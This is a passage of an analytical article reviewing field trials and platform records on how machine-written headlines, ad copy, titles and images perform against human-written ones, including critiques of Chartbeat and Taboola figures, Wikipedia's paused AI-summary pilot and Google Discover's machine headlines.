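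Noise in the training examples probably contributed to the difficulty. Suppose a post goes out in 600 emails, Nextdoor's average, with each subject line used in half of them, and 5% of recipients click. Each line then gets about 15 clicks, and the ratio of the two click rates has a standard error of about 36%. With so few clicks, many lines would pass the 10% margin by chance.

Two attempts to improve the system brought no clear gain. When ChatGPT proposed five lines instead of one, the best of the five scored 42% higher with the reward model, but a live test, which the researchers suspect was noisy, showed no promising improvement in engagement. The higher score is weak evidence because the winner's curse applies to it too. The researchers also trained a model to write winning lines directly. The reward model preferred its lines to the control, or rated them equal, in 84% of cases, but 72%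 of those lines were identical to the control. The trained model had largely learned to copy the opening words.

Zeng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the session figures, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 1% gain is. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* reports that Nextdoor nevertheless put the system into production and then experimented with push notifications and invitation emails.

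### Editors' headlines at Baidu

Baidu's 2026 trial produced a similar pattern with a newer model and a stronger control, the original editorial headline. Chen and colleagues first trained a model on headlines that had attracted many clicks and showed readers its output with no further selection, and CTR fell by 1.50%. When a bandit algorithm chose among several of the model's headlines, CTR rose to 1.37% above the control. Training the model to write more varied headlines increased the gain to 2.28%, and choosing a headline for each user, which completed the system, increased it to 2.57%.

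Baidu's bandit algorithm drops machine headlines that do worse than the original, so readers can keep seeing the editor's headline when no machine headline does better. At both Baidu and Nextdoor, machine text did worse than the original when it always replaced it, and the gain came from a system that could choose between the two.

Neither company applied the same selection process to several human-written lines, so the trials can't show how much of the gain depends on machine writing.

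### Titles for videos that had none

The largest of these trials by number of writers took place on a short-video platform in Asia in August 2023. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,048,033 people who posted about 10.7 million videos in two weeks. Half found a machine-written title in the title box when they uploaded a video, and could keep, edit or delete it. The rest had an empty box. A model generated each title from a few frames of the video and any on-screen text.

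Videos in the treatment group had 0.9% more total watch time and 1.6% more valid watches, meaning watches of at least seven seconds (or of the whole video, if shorter). The biggest change was in the share of videos with a title, which was 59% in the control group and 83% in the treatment group, a relative increase of 41.4%. For many of these videos, the comparison was therefore between a machine's title and no title.

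Viewers rarely notice the titles, which are small and sit in the bottom left corner of the screen. The platform's recommendation system uses them to work out what a video is about and who might like it. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on 94 million later recommendations and found that the system predicted likes, shares and follows more accurately for videos from the treatment group. The gain probably came mainly from giving the recommendation system more information rather than from wording that appeals to people.

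The average also hides a loss for news and how-to videos, where access to machine titles reduced valid watches by 1.4% and watch time by 1.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these videos already had more detailed human titles. Before the trial, they were only slightly more likely to have a title (61%, compared with 57% of other videos), so if the explanation is right, the quality of the human titles must matter more than their number.

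The 1.6% average gain could also differ a lot from the gain in total watches. Zhang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of each video's watches, so a video that goes from 10 watches to 20 counts as much as one that goes from a million to two million. The trial also covered only about 2% of the platform's users. Some of the extra watches may have replaced watches of videos outside the trial, in which case offering the tool to everyone would bring a smaller gain.

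Creators in the treatment group used the machine's title unchanged on about 23% of their videos. Zhang and colleagues estimate that doing so raised valid watches by 7.1%. They attribute the whole difference between the two groups to the unchanged titles, which overstates the effect if titles that creators edited, or wrote after seeing the suggestion, also attracted viewers.

Zhang and colleagues then compared machine titles with human ones. Randomisation didn't allow a direct comparison, because creators chose whether to use the suggestion, so the researchers matched titled videos in the treatment group with similar titled videos in the control group. The treatment videos had 37.9% fewer valid watches, and the researchers concluded that machine titles were generally of lower quality than human ones.

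A loss that large is hard to reconcile with the trial's overall result. About 2.1 million of the treatment group's 5.4 million videos were eligible for the matched comparison. If the suggestions had cut watches of those videos by 38%, the remaining videos would have needed a gain of about 39% for the whole group to come out 1.6% ahead. Yet more than two million of the remaining videos had titles but had received no suggestion, because of a technical fault. A more likely explanation is that many videos in the comparison had a title only because the machine supplied one. Their creators may have put less effort into the videos too, and matching on past behaviour doesn't fully correct for that.

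Editing appeared to reverse the result. Where the final title had less than 20% similarity to the machine's suggestion, treatment videos had 16.5% more valid watches and 12.9% more watch time than matched control videos. In the paper's example, the machine proposed "Enjoy the Beauty of Nature" and the creator posted "Lush Mountains and Flowing Streams: Embrace Nature's Serenity". Zhang and colleagues take these gains as evidence that people and machines write better titles together. In a survey of 1,925 creators, some said the suggestions gave them ideas. But a title with less than 20% similarity could also come from a creator who deleted the suggestion and wrote a title alone, and people who take that trouble may also make better videos. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning some creators to edit a suggestion and others to write a title without one.

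An online shop found a similar benefit from using machine-written text to fill gaps in its product descriptions. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes seven trials at a large cross-border retail platform. In one, from December 2023, about 4.8 million shoppers saw product descriptions either as they were or with machine-written text added. Nearly half of the shop's own products had little or no description before the trial. Sales rose by roughly 2% to 3%, and returns did not increase. The machine-written text never replaced human-written text, so the trial measured the value of having more text.

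### Keyword adverts against templates

Amazon researchers have tested machine-written copy for the adverts that appear beside search results (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*). The control adverts used templates that people had written for a whole category of products rather than for each keyword, along the lines of "Come Find Your Favorite" followed by the search keyword. In the treatment, the language model Claude Haiku wrote copy for each keyword using details of relevant products.

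The first test covered 3,000 keywords. Click-through rate rose by 1.21 percentage points on mobile phones (p = 0.055) and 0.38 points on desktop computers (p = 0.269), but neither increase was statistically significant. About one in ten machine-written adverts was irrelevant to the products on sale. For the keyword "Stanley Cup", for example, the system wrote about ice hockey when shoppers wanted a popular brand of drinking cup.

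The researchers then changed two things. They took the product details from the shop's own search results, which reduced the irrelevant adverts to about 1%, and they adopted a style that the search engine recommended, with calls to action and the keyword in the text. A second test, on 10,000 keywords, gave these results:

| Measure | Mobile | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | +8% | +9% |
| Impressions | +8% | +12% |
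| CTR, in percentage points | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Cost per click | −0.35% | −0.22% (not significant) |

The paper's abstract describes the 9% as a rise in click-through rate, but the results show it as a rise in clicks. People who saw the new adverts were not detectably more likely to click on them. Clicks rose because the search engine showed the adverts more often. Its ranking system probably favoured copy that matched the keyword and followed its advice on style. The desktop figures are also puzzling, because if impressions rose by 12% and clicks by 9%, the overall click-through rate should have fallen by about 3%, not risen. The paper may have averaged the change across keywords instead of pooling all the clicks.

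More clicks at a slightly lower price are useful to an advertiser whatever the cause, but the test is limited evidence about wording. The treatment combined machine writing with product details and a recommended style, and the control had none of these. A person who wrote a separate advert for each of 10,000 keywords might have gained as much, but nobody would pay a person to do that, so the machine has a practical advantage.

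Mercari, an online marketplace, chose a slightly tougher control for its marketing emails: a template that was already personalised. It named the first item recommended to that user, such as a pair of trainers, and added that this and other items were on sale. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes the trial, in which users who had recently stopped opening the app received either this title or one from a language model. The researchers expected more varied titles to increase repeat opens in particular, but the trial couldn't measure this because it lasted one week and sent each person only one email.

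### Sellers, marketing staff and advertising teams

One of the trials at Fang and colleagues' retailer comes much closer to a test of machine paraphrase. Over twelve days in January 2024, the company advertised 1,244,016 products on Google. Half kept the titles their sellers had written, and a language model rewrote the sellers' titles for the other half. The price and picture stayed the same.

In the five trials with detailed sales data, the effects ranged from no detectable effect in advertising to 16.3% for a customer service chatbot. The chatbot was compared with an automatic notice that no service was available. Fang and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on what the company was doing before. They also note that the title model was not trained for advertising, so it may have left out the features that shoppers search for.

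The advertising trial could easily have missed a worthwhile effect, even with some 622,000 products in each group. Most products sold nothing during the twelve days, and the standard deviation of sales per product was about 23 times the mean. With that much variation, a simple comparison has 80% power only for a change in sales of about 11% or more, so the machine titles could have raised or lowered sales by 5% without producing a clear result.

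The same retailer also tested push notifications on 13.7 million people in December 2023. Its staff normally wrote a few dozen messages a month, and the control group received about 2,000 different messages in all. A language model produced nearly 2.7 million for the treatment group. The two groups' messages therefore differed in variety and personalisation as well as in who wrote them. Only about 40% of the treatment group received a machine message, because the company was introducing the system cautiously. If those messages had raised sales by 5% among the people who received them, the difference between the full groups would have been about 2%.

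In other trials, a person and a machine work on the same text. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes a field test on the social network X with 2,000 adverts, of which 1,152 came from teams of a person and an AI agent and the rest from teams of people. The researchers ran them in 400 campaigns covering separate areas, with five adverts competing in each. They measured clicks, cost per click and how long people spent on the document behind the link. (Meta's own large advertising trial can't make this comparison, because advertisers in both of its groups had a language model.)

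*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a paper from the same research group, found no significant overall advantage in CTR or viewing time for adverts from the mixed teams. It does report an indirect benefit, in that working with AI improved human raters' scores for the text, and adverts with higher-scoring text got more clicks and longer views. But the researchers didn't assign text quality at random, so other differences between the adverts could explain that link. The overall comparison between the two kinds of team is more reliable.

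The raters had also estimated how likely people were to click on each advert. Those estimates did not predict the click rates on X.

### Preferences in a survey

Studies that ask people which advert they prefer call for caution. The best-known figure from *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) is that people chose machine adverts 51.14% of the time and human ones 48.86%. The paper calls these choices "clicks", but they came from a survey of 400 paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who saw four one-line adverts for an invented phone and had to choose one.

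Two of the lines came from GPT-3.5 and two from earlier research on advertising. One of each pair targeted people who are open to new experiences, and the other targeted people who are prone to worry:

| Target | Human line | Machine line |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31.82% | 26.21% |
| Neuroticism | 17.04% | 24.93% |

Humans wrote both the most popular and the least popular of the four lines. With 400 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the machine's total runs from about 46% to 56%, so the survey found no clear difference. It also compared only two human lines with two machine lines. If the researchers had picked a better human line about worry, the total could have favoured the human lines.

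A second study in the same paper used much newer models, including GPT-5, and 800 participants. Each participant saw one human advert and one machine advert, both using the same method of persuasion. This time, participants chose the machine advert in 59.1% of cases. The machine's share was 63.0% for adverts that appealed to authority, 62.5% for those that stressed the product's popularity and 59.5% for those that gave logical reasons. For adverts that stressed scarcity, it was 51.5%, which was not a significant lead.

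The machine may well have improved, but the two studies can't measure by how much. The adverts in the second study included pictures, and many participants who explained their choice mentioned colours or how well the picture fitted the text. One of the researchers also chose each machine advert from the output of three language models. There were only four pairs of adverts, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the four human ones. People choosing between two adverts also give both more attention than most adverts get, so a live test on a busy page might produce a different winner, or no clicks on either.

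### A newspaper trial with separate headlines and bodies

A trial now under way in a newsroom avoids several of these problems. Researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz and the University of Hong Kong registered it in August 2025 with the Styria Media Group, a newspaper publisher. According to the registration by Brottrager (2025), *AI in the Newsroom*, readers of a regional newspaper receive articles written by a journalist, by a language model, or by the two together. All versions of an article draw on the same scientific sources and go through the same editorial process.

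The headline and the body can come from different writers. Readers already on the newspaper's site fall into five groups, while those who arrive from elsewhere always see the journalist's headline and fall into three:

| Headline | Body | Readers on the site | Readers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 22% | 33.3% |
| Human | Machine | 17% | 33.3% |
| Human | Joint | 17% | 33.3% |
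| Machine | Machine | 22% | – |
| Joint | Joint | 22% | – |

This arrangement allows a fair comparison of reading time because three groups see the same human headline and discover only after clicking whether a person, a machine or both wrote the body. The people who click should be alike on average, so a difference in reading time must come from the body. The researchers can also compare clicks across the three headlines, since nobody sees the body before clicking.

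No group gets a machine-written headline with a human-written article. If people who click on a machine headline leave sooner, the trial won't show whether they would have stayed for a journalist's article. That combination matters because many newsroom tools suggest headlines for articles that journalists have already written.

The researchers plan to collect about 232,700 impressions for the click analysis and 53,540 article views for the reading-time analysis, from at least ten articles. They expect to detect a change of 2% to 3% in average reading time, but a change in clicks would have to be about 10%. If the journalist's headlines have a click-through rate of 2%, the researchers should be able to detect a machine rate of 2.2% but would probably miss one of 2.1%. The lifts Baidu reported are far below 10%.

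Those calculations cover only the ten chosen articles, which are all based on scientific sources and are a small sample of what a newspaper publishes. A machine that summarises research well might do worse with a council meeting or a football match. Testing more articles would help with this and with the limit on clicks. The trial is due to run until August 2027, and its registry entry, last updated in September 2025, contains no results.

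## Comparisons drawn from headline tools and advertising platforms

Companies that sell headline tools and advertising space hold records of many more stories and adverts than any newsroom trial could cover. But the people who produced those stories and adverts decided for themselves when to use machine text in their ordinary work. If those decisions are related to the results, a simple comparison is misleading, a problem researchers call selection.

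Suppose that an editor's first headlines at the Eastfield news site usually get a click-through rate of 2%, but a few get only 1.5%. Any alternative headline gets 2%, whether the editor or a model writes it. The editor uses the model only for alternatives to the weak headlines and writes the others without it. Tests of model-written headlines will then show an average lift of 33%, and tests of human-written ones will show none, although a human rewrite of the weak headlines would have gained just as much. The weakness of the original is a confounder because it affects both the decision to use the model and the test result.

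Statistical corrections for confounding often fail, even with very detailed data. *Close Enough?* (Gordon and Moakler, 2022) tested whether two standard methods could recover the results of 663 randomised experiments on Facebook adverts without using the randomisation. The methods were unreliable, despite having more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For one group of outcomes, the median lift was 83% by one method and 173% by the other. Comparing two wordings is easier than measuring whether an advert works at all, but a headline tool records much less about why an editor asked for a suggestion than Facebook recorded about its users.

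### Chartbeat's win rates

Chartbeat analysed the headline tests its customers ran from January to June 2025. Tests without a machine-written headline outnumbered tests with one ten to one.

| Measure | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests won, where a machine headline took part | 27% | 26% (the original) |
| CTR lift, winning headlines only | 55% | 50% |
| CTR lift, all tests | 32% | 6% |
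| Lift in engaged clicks, winning headlines only | 68% | 54% |
| Lift in engaged clicks, all tests | 38% | 7% |

Only the first row compares headlines within the same tests. The other rows compare tests that included a machine-written headline with tests on other stories that didn't. Chartbeat concludes from the table that machine-written headlines do better on average.

The one-point lead in wins could easily be chance. Chartbeat doesn't publish the number of tests, but a lead that small would need about 20,000 tests to be statistically significant. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) counted just over a million Chartbeat tests between April 2015 and April 2020, or about 100,000 every six months. If customers were still testing at that rate in 2025, about 9,000 tests would have included a machine headline.

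Equal numbers of wins don't show that suggested and original headlines are equally good, because the side with more variants has more chances to win. If newsrooms typically tried two suggestions at a time, each suggestion won only about half as often as the original did. Before the tool existed, 74% of the tests that Hagar and colleagues analysed had just two variants, but suggestions make a third or fourth easy to add. Chartbeat could settle this, because its software records how many variants each test had and which ones came from the tool, according to the company's *Report Types*.

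The machine headlines also include some human work. An engineer explains in Chartbeat's *In conversation* that the tool gives a language model the article, its current headline and, where available, headlines that won earlier tests. An editor picks from the suggestions, can rewrite them, and decides whether the result still counts as AI-assisted. Chartbeat warns that it relies on users to flag machine headlines, so one pasted in from ChatGPT may well be recorded as human. An early version of the tool wrote "murderer" instead of "suspect". Editors can catch such errors before a test begins, so the win rates cover only suggestions that an editor has approved, and the model's unchecked output might do better or worse.

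The two win rates add up to 53%. In the other 47% of tests, either a different human-written headline won or there was no winner. A test can end without a winner because an editor cancels it or because the headlines are too similar to separate, a particular risk with close paraphrases. According to Chartbeat's troubleshooting advice, a test also stops after 15 minutes with no winner if the software can't find the headline on the page that nearly all visitors load.

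Chartbeat's *Why do many of my headline experiments complete at or just after 20 minutes* describes the 20-minute rule as a way to finish tests between "two roughly equal headlines". Wins under this rule go to human-written and machine-written headlines about equally often, so they bring the two percentages closer together and could hide a real difference in either direction.

### The gap between 32% and 6%

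The lifts across all tests are the most striking figures in Chartbeat's analysis. The company suggests that machine-written headlines help even when they lose a test, perhaps because they lead teams to try new ideas.

Chartbeat doesn't explain how it calculated these averages. Its software leaves the lift blank when the original wins or when there is no winner. If the company counted the blanks as zero, the average lift is the share of tests that an alternative won, multiplied by the average lift in those tests. Using the lifts for winning headlines, the shares would have to be:

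- tests with a machine headline: 58% × 55% ≈ 32%
- tests without one: 12% × 50% = 6%

Nearly all of the gap would then come from how often *any* alternative won. Machine headlines won 27% of their tests, which accounts for about 15 of the 32 points (0.27 × 55), and alternatives that people wrote would account for the other 17.

An alternative might win more often in the tests that included a machine headline because the originals were weaker, as in the Eastfield example. Editors may also have used the tool mostly for stories near the top of the homepage, where tests finish sooner. In an older analysis, Chartbeat estimated that, for a site with 100 test impressions a minute, moving a test from a position with a 2% CTR to one with 8% would raise the chance of a result within 25 minutes from about 50% to nearly 90%. A few busy sites could also dominate the figures. Half of the sites in Hagar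 and colleagues' data ran 19 tests or fewer in five years, while a couple ran tens of thousands.

The implied 12% for ordinary tests is also suspiciously low. Chartbeat's *Optimize headlines, engage audiences with data-informed experimentation*, which predates the machine suggestions, gave a 62% chance that a test would bring in more readers. The company may have calculated the 6% differently, for example by averaging in the losing variants. Without the method, neither figure can support a claim about machine headlines.

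The same older article reported an average lift of 78% when an alternative won, compared with 50% for human winners in 2025. The machine's five-point lead among winners looks small next to this 28-point difference between Chartbeat's analyses of human headlines.

Having more variants could also produce a lead of that size. In Chartbeat's older data, the winner of a two-way test had a CTR about 23% above the test's average, or about 60% above the loser's (1.23 / 0.77). In a five-way test, the winner's CTR was about 50% above the average, or about 71% above a typical loser's (1.5 / 0.875). If tests with machine suggestions had more variants, their winners would show larger lifts even if the machine wrote no better than the editor.

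The winning machine headlines increased engaged clicks by more than they increased clicks, which is some evidence that they weren't clickbait. Dividing 1.68 by 1.55 gives 1.08, so people who clicked on them were about 8% more likely to stay for 15 seconds than people who clicked on the original. For human winners the figure was about 3%. But Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology* explains that the software uses both clicks and reading data to choose the winner, so winners of either kind should do well on this measure. The 8% and 3% figures also, again, come from different stories.

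The near-tie in wins is the result that holds up. When newsrooms chose to test machine suggestions, the suggestions won about as often as the originals, though nobody outside Chartbeat can tell how many attempts that took. The lifts of 55% and 50% may be accurate averages of what the dashboards displayed, inflated in both cases by the winner's curse. Neither these lifts nor the 32% and 6% figures show that one kind of headline is better. Chartbeat sells the tool, so it has an interest in the more favourable reading. If it published the number of tests and variants, others could check that reading.

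### Sibling adverts at Taboola

Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, dealt with selection better. They studied Taboola, an American company that places adverts on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023, Taboola released a free tool that makes pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion 2 and writes captions with GPT-3.5. They obtained records of 305,121 adverts that ran between June and August that year and received 16.4 billion impressions.

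Only 6% of the advertisers had used the tool by the end of that period, and they may have differed from the rest in many ways. The researchers therefore looked for "sibling" adverts that differed in as little as possible except the picture:

1. They kept campaigns in which one advertiser used both machine-made and human-made pictures to promote the same product, with the same aim and the same page behind the link.
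2. Within a campaign, they compared only adverts created on the same day, so that the news and the season would affect both kinds equally.
3. When the first advert in a group stopped running, they stopped counting for the whole group. Advertisers keep successful adverts going for longer, which would otherwise distort the comparison.

The remaining sample had 4,633 adverts from 202 advertisers, in 1,186 groups. The machine-made pictures got 885,434 clicks from 117 million impressions, a click-through rate of 0.76%. The human-made ones got 1,639,340 clicks from 252.5 million impressions, or 0.65%. The machine-made pictures' rate was 17% higher, a difference far too large to be chance with so many impressions.

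The 17% lift disappeared when the researchers compared each advert only with its own siblings. Machine-made pictures then had a CTR about 7% lower, or about 4% lower after further controls for the price of the impressions and for features of the text and picture. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from about 13% lower to 6% higher, so a modest loss or a small gain is still possible, but a 17% advantage is well outside the range.

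The raw figures mislead, even though they come from matched adverts, because adding up all the clicks undoes the matching. Suppose there are only two campaigns. Adverts for gazebos get a CTR of 1.0% and adverts for bank accounts get 0.5%, whichever picture they use. If gazebos account for 52% of the impressions for machine-made pictures but only 30% of those for human-made ones, the totals are:

- machine-made: 0.52 × 1.0% + 0.48 × 0.5% = 0.76%
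- human-made: 0.30 × 1.0% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 0.65%

The pictures make no difference in this example, yet the totals match the real ones.

Accounts of the study give different sample sizes. The full set of adverts had 16.4 billion impressions, of which the siblings account for about 370 million. Taboola announced more than 500 million impressions and 3 million clicks, according to PPC Land's *AI ads perform as well as humans if they don't look AI-made* (2026). Taboola may have included the days that the researchers cut off, because the number of siblings is still 4,633 in Netzer's *AI in Disguise* (2026), a conference abstract from the following month. Taboola's advertising site, Realize, presents click-through rates of 0.76% and 0.65% as averages for more than 300,000 adverts, but the click counts in the paper show that they come from the siblings alone.

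Even with matching, Taboola's system chose who saw each advert, so the estimates combine the effects of the picture and the targeting. Machine-made pictures also got about 27% fewer impressions a day than the human-made pictures they were matched with. The researchers treat this as no difference because it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but a gap that large could matter. Their results still held in the first few days of each campaign, before the system had learned much about whom to target.

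### Pictures that look machine-made

Exner and colleagues suspected that the average combined two opposite effects. They had five paid raters judge each of the 1,751 different pictures on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The raters mistook about a quarter of the human-made pictures for machine-made ones, and nearly half of the machine-made pictures for human-made ones.

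Machine-made pictures did better than human-made ones only when they didn't look machine-made. The researchers' estimates imply roughly these differences:

| How the picture looked to raters | Share of machine-made pictures | CTR compared with a human-made picture that looked the same |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely human-made | 6% | +33% |
| Likely human-made | 41% | +17% |
| Not sure | 12% | +3% |
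| Likely machine-made | 33% | −10% |
| Definitely machine-made | 8% | −21% |

The paper attributes this pattern to people's aversion to machines. But the pictures' appearance was not randomly assigned, and a picture that looks artificial may have other faults. Raters were more likely to suspect a machine when a picture had strong colours or contained text, and less likely when it showed a large face. Any of these features could affect clicks directly, and the researchers could control only for those they could measure. Human-made pictures that looked machine-made also had a low raw CTR, 0.55% against 0.67% for the rest, which suggests that the pictures themselves are part of the problem.

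More clicks are of little use to an advertiser if fewer of them lead to sales. For campaigns that aimed at purchases, the researchers found no significant difference in conversions per click, whether or not the pictures looked machine-made. The estimate favoured machine-made pictures, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% lower odds of a conversion to 46% higher. A large loss of sales is therefore unlikely, but the data don't show whether machine-made pictures raise or lower conversions per click.

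Image models have also improved since 2023. When the researchers remade 48 of the pictures with 2024 models, the results looked somewhat less artificial. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a purpose-built system whose pictures got more clicks than human designers' pictures.

### From pictures to captions

The Taboola study was designed to measure the effect of pictures, and its results for wording are much weaker. In the comparison with full controls, machine-written captions had a CTR about 11% lower than human-written ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% lower to 34% higher, which covers almost any plausible effect. Many sibling adverts may also have had identical wording. In slides for a talk, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues show four pairs of adverts, and the two adverts in each pair have the same caption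 but different pictures.

Captions are also harder to classify than pictures. Taboola records a picture or caption as machine-made only if the advertiser used it unchanged. A caption counts as human once someone changes a word or two, which anyone can do, while few advertisers can easily alter a picture. This is one reason the researchers concentrated on pictures.

An AI tool can also affect text and images by different amounts. In the trial on X described in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, an AI judge rated the text of adverts from mixed teams higher than text from human teams, but found no difference in image quality. Taboola's image results therefore can't substitute for results on captions or headlines.

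The idea that machine text does worse when it *looks* like machine text is still worth testing, and it resembles the Nextdoor researchers' explanation for ChatGPT's poor subject lines. A live test could compare two machine paraphrases of the same headline, only one of which readers recognise as machine-written. Matching siblings would also work for captions if a platform recorded the edits.

### Ordinary use and the people who opted in

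Exner and colleagues averaged over 202 advertisers with many kinds of product, so their result doesn't depend on a few adverts that researchers picked. Their records also show differences between advertisers that a trial at one company would miss. Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from machine-made pictures. Advertisers who buy clicks to show visitors more adverts did worse with machine-made pictures, perhaps because they had already refined their own methods.

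Records of ordinary use also reflect what people do with the machine's suggestions. Chartbeat's editors rejected some suggestions and rewrote others, whereas the online retailer in the advertising trial replaced its sellers' titles automatically. A newsroom that plans to keep its editors involved may learn more from the Chartbeat records, if it can separate the effect of the headlines from the effect of editors choosing when to use them.

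Neither set of records can show what would happen if everyone used the tools. The 94% of advertisers who hadn't tried Taboola's tool might have got better or worse results from it than those who had, and matching siblings within the other 6% provides no information about them. The same is true of stories for which editors never asked Chartbeat for a suggestion. Chartbeat could test this by offering suggestions on a random half of stories and comparing clicks between the two halves, including stories where the editor ignored the offer.

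## Platforms that replaced or summarised other people's words

In three recent cases, platforms decided when to use machine-written text on other people's work, a choice that Chartbeat's editors and Taboola's advertisers made for themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, planned to put machine-written summaries above volunteers' articles. Google put machine-written headlines on news stories, and Instagram gave users' posts machine-written titles that appear only in search engines.

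### Summaries on Wikipedia

*Simple Article Summaries*, the project's public page on MediaWiki, lists the Wikimedia Foundation's reasons for trying a language model. Many Wikipedia articles are long, and their language is too difficult for the average adult. Volunteers have written simpler versions by hand, but only in a few languages, and they often have to rewrite what they have already written.

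The Foundation began with small studies. In October 2024, it showed eight people a machine summary of the article on dopamine, and they found it useful and trusted it. From 4 to 17 December, it added summaries to some articles for people who had installed a browser extension for trying out new features. Each summary was labelled "unverified" and sat in a closed box that readers had to click to open. The Foundation counted 10,198 impressions and 825 clicks to open the box, a rate of 8.09%. It also asked readers whether the summary was useful, and 75.2% of the 101 answers were "yes".

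These figures are weak evidence that the summaries helped anyone. The published results include no control group, so they don't show whether readers with a summary understood more or stayed longer than readers without one. A click on a closed box mainly shows curiosity. The answers came from people who had installed the extension, opened a summary and chosen to respond, and there was about one answer for every eight openings. Someone who needs a summary because the article is too difficult is also unlikely to notice when the summary contradicts it.

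The Foundation next planned a two-week pilot on the mobile site in June 2025. About 10% of mobile visitors would have been able to switch the summaries on, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea*. The Foundation set its measures of success in advance, which stops a team from picking whichever figure looks best afterwards. It wanted a click rate above 4% and no harm to session length, page views or visits from one article to another. But 4% was half the rate from the December test, and none of the measures covered accuracy.

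The Foundation announced the pilot on 2 June, according to *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Editors objected at length on Wikipedia's *Village pump (technical)*, a public forum, and several threatened to leave. One editor checked the Foundation's example, a summary of the dopamine article, and found that the article supported only one of the summary's five sentences. For instance, the summary said that dopamine creates "a sense of pleasure", while the article describes this as a popular idea that differs from current opinion in pharmacology.

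The summaries came from Aya, a freely downloadable model made by Cohere. Another editor asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the same article and got a paragraph that matched the article's introduction. A third asked Gemini about Genghis Khan and counted two errors in 162 words. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2025.

Other objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. Wikipedia articles already open with a summary, called the lead, and editors sometimes spend weeks agreeing on its wording. The machine-written summary would have appeared above the lead. Volunteers would have had to check each summary, and again whenever the article changed. Some editors also thought that even a short trial could damage Wikipedia's reputation, because people would hear about it, assume the site no longer cared about checking facts,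 and never learn that the trial had ended.

A few editors defended the trial. One worried about the future of a project that couldn't run a two-week experiment, and another pointed out that readers might like the summaries even if editors hated them. A critic answered that a site may reasonably test small changes to its interface without asking readers, but not content that could mislead them.

Reports disagree about when the Foundation decided to pause the pilot. Soni and colleagues put the decision after 11 days of discussion, and the press reported it around 11 June. But an editor's forum comment from 5 June, at 01:59 UTC, mentions the decision, so it came within about three days of the pilot's announcement. Some reports also confuse the two tests. Wiggers (2025), in *Wikipedia pauses AI-generated summaries pilot after editors protest*, describes the June plan as a test for people with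 the browser extension, but that describes the December test. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* refers to an experiment that "showed users" the summaries, but the mobile pilot never ran.

A Foundation spokesperson told 404 Media that the aim had been to gauge interest and work out how volunteers could moderate such summaries. According to *"Yuck": Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt*, a manager admitted that the Foundation should have introduced the idea better when it first raised it on the forum in March. Because the pilot didn't go ahead, nobody knows whether the summaries would have helped people who struggle with the articles. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article text, except to copyedit one's own writing or translate from other Wikipedias.

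### Four-word headlines in Google Discover

Google Discover is a feed of news and other stories that opens with a right swipe from the home screen of a Google Pixel or Samsung Galaxy phone. In early December 2025, *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (Hollister, 2025) reported that some stories in the feed now had machine-written headlines of about four words. The affected stories included some from The Verge, the American technology site where Hollister is an editor, and others from Ars Technica, Wccftech, PC Gamer and 9to5Google.

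| Original headline | Google's headline | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "[Valve's new device] looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | Valve had not announced a price |
| "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds ..." | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | The charger makes little difference to speed |
| "Radeon RX 9070 XT Outsells ... On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | The story covered one shop's sales in one week |
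| "'Child labor is unbeatable': Baldur's Gate 3 ..." | "BG3 players exploit children" | Few people would realise that BG3 is a video game |
| "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" | "Microsoft developers using AI" | Without "how", the headline contains no news |

The machine headline "Origami model wins prize" was accurate, but it left out that the winner was 14 and that the model could hold 10,000 times its own weight. Journalists collected the examples because they were bad, so people outside Google can't use them to estimate what share of the headlines misled readers.

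The publisher's name appeared beside the machine headline, so readers could easily assume that the publisher had written it. Readers saw a notice that AI had generated something only if they tapped "See more", and the notice didn't specify what. "Steam Machine price revealed" especially annoyed PC Gamer's writer because Google tells sites not to promise a revelation that the article doesn't contain, and sites that break its rules risk a lower ranking. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* also points out that Google's guidelines for Discover reject clickbait. A publisher that had written some of these headlines itself might have lost traffic as a result.

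Google told The Verge in December that this was "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users", and described the change as a new placement for existing headlines. Hollister (2026), in *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, reports that Google said in January that the headlines were part of a feature it had launched the previous year, which "performs well for user satisfaction". Google also said that each headline drew on several sites and was "not a rewrite of an individual article headline". It declined The Verge's request for an interview.

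### Topics, articles and user satisfaction

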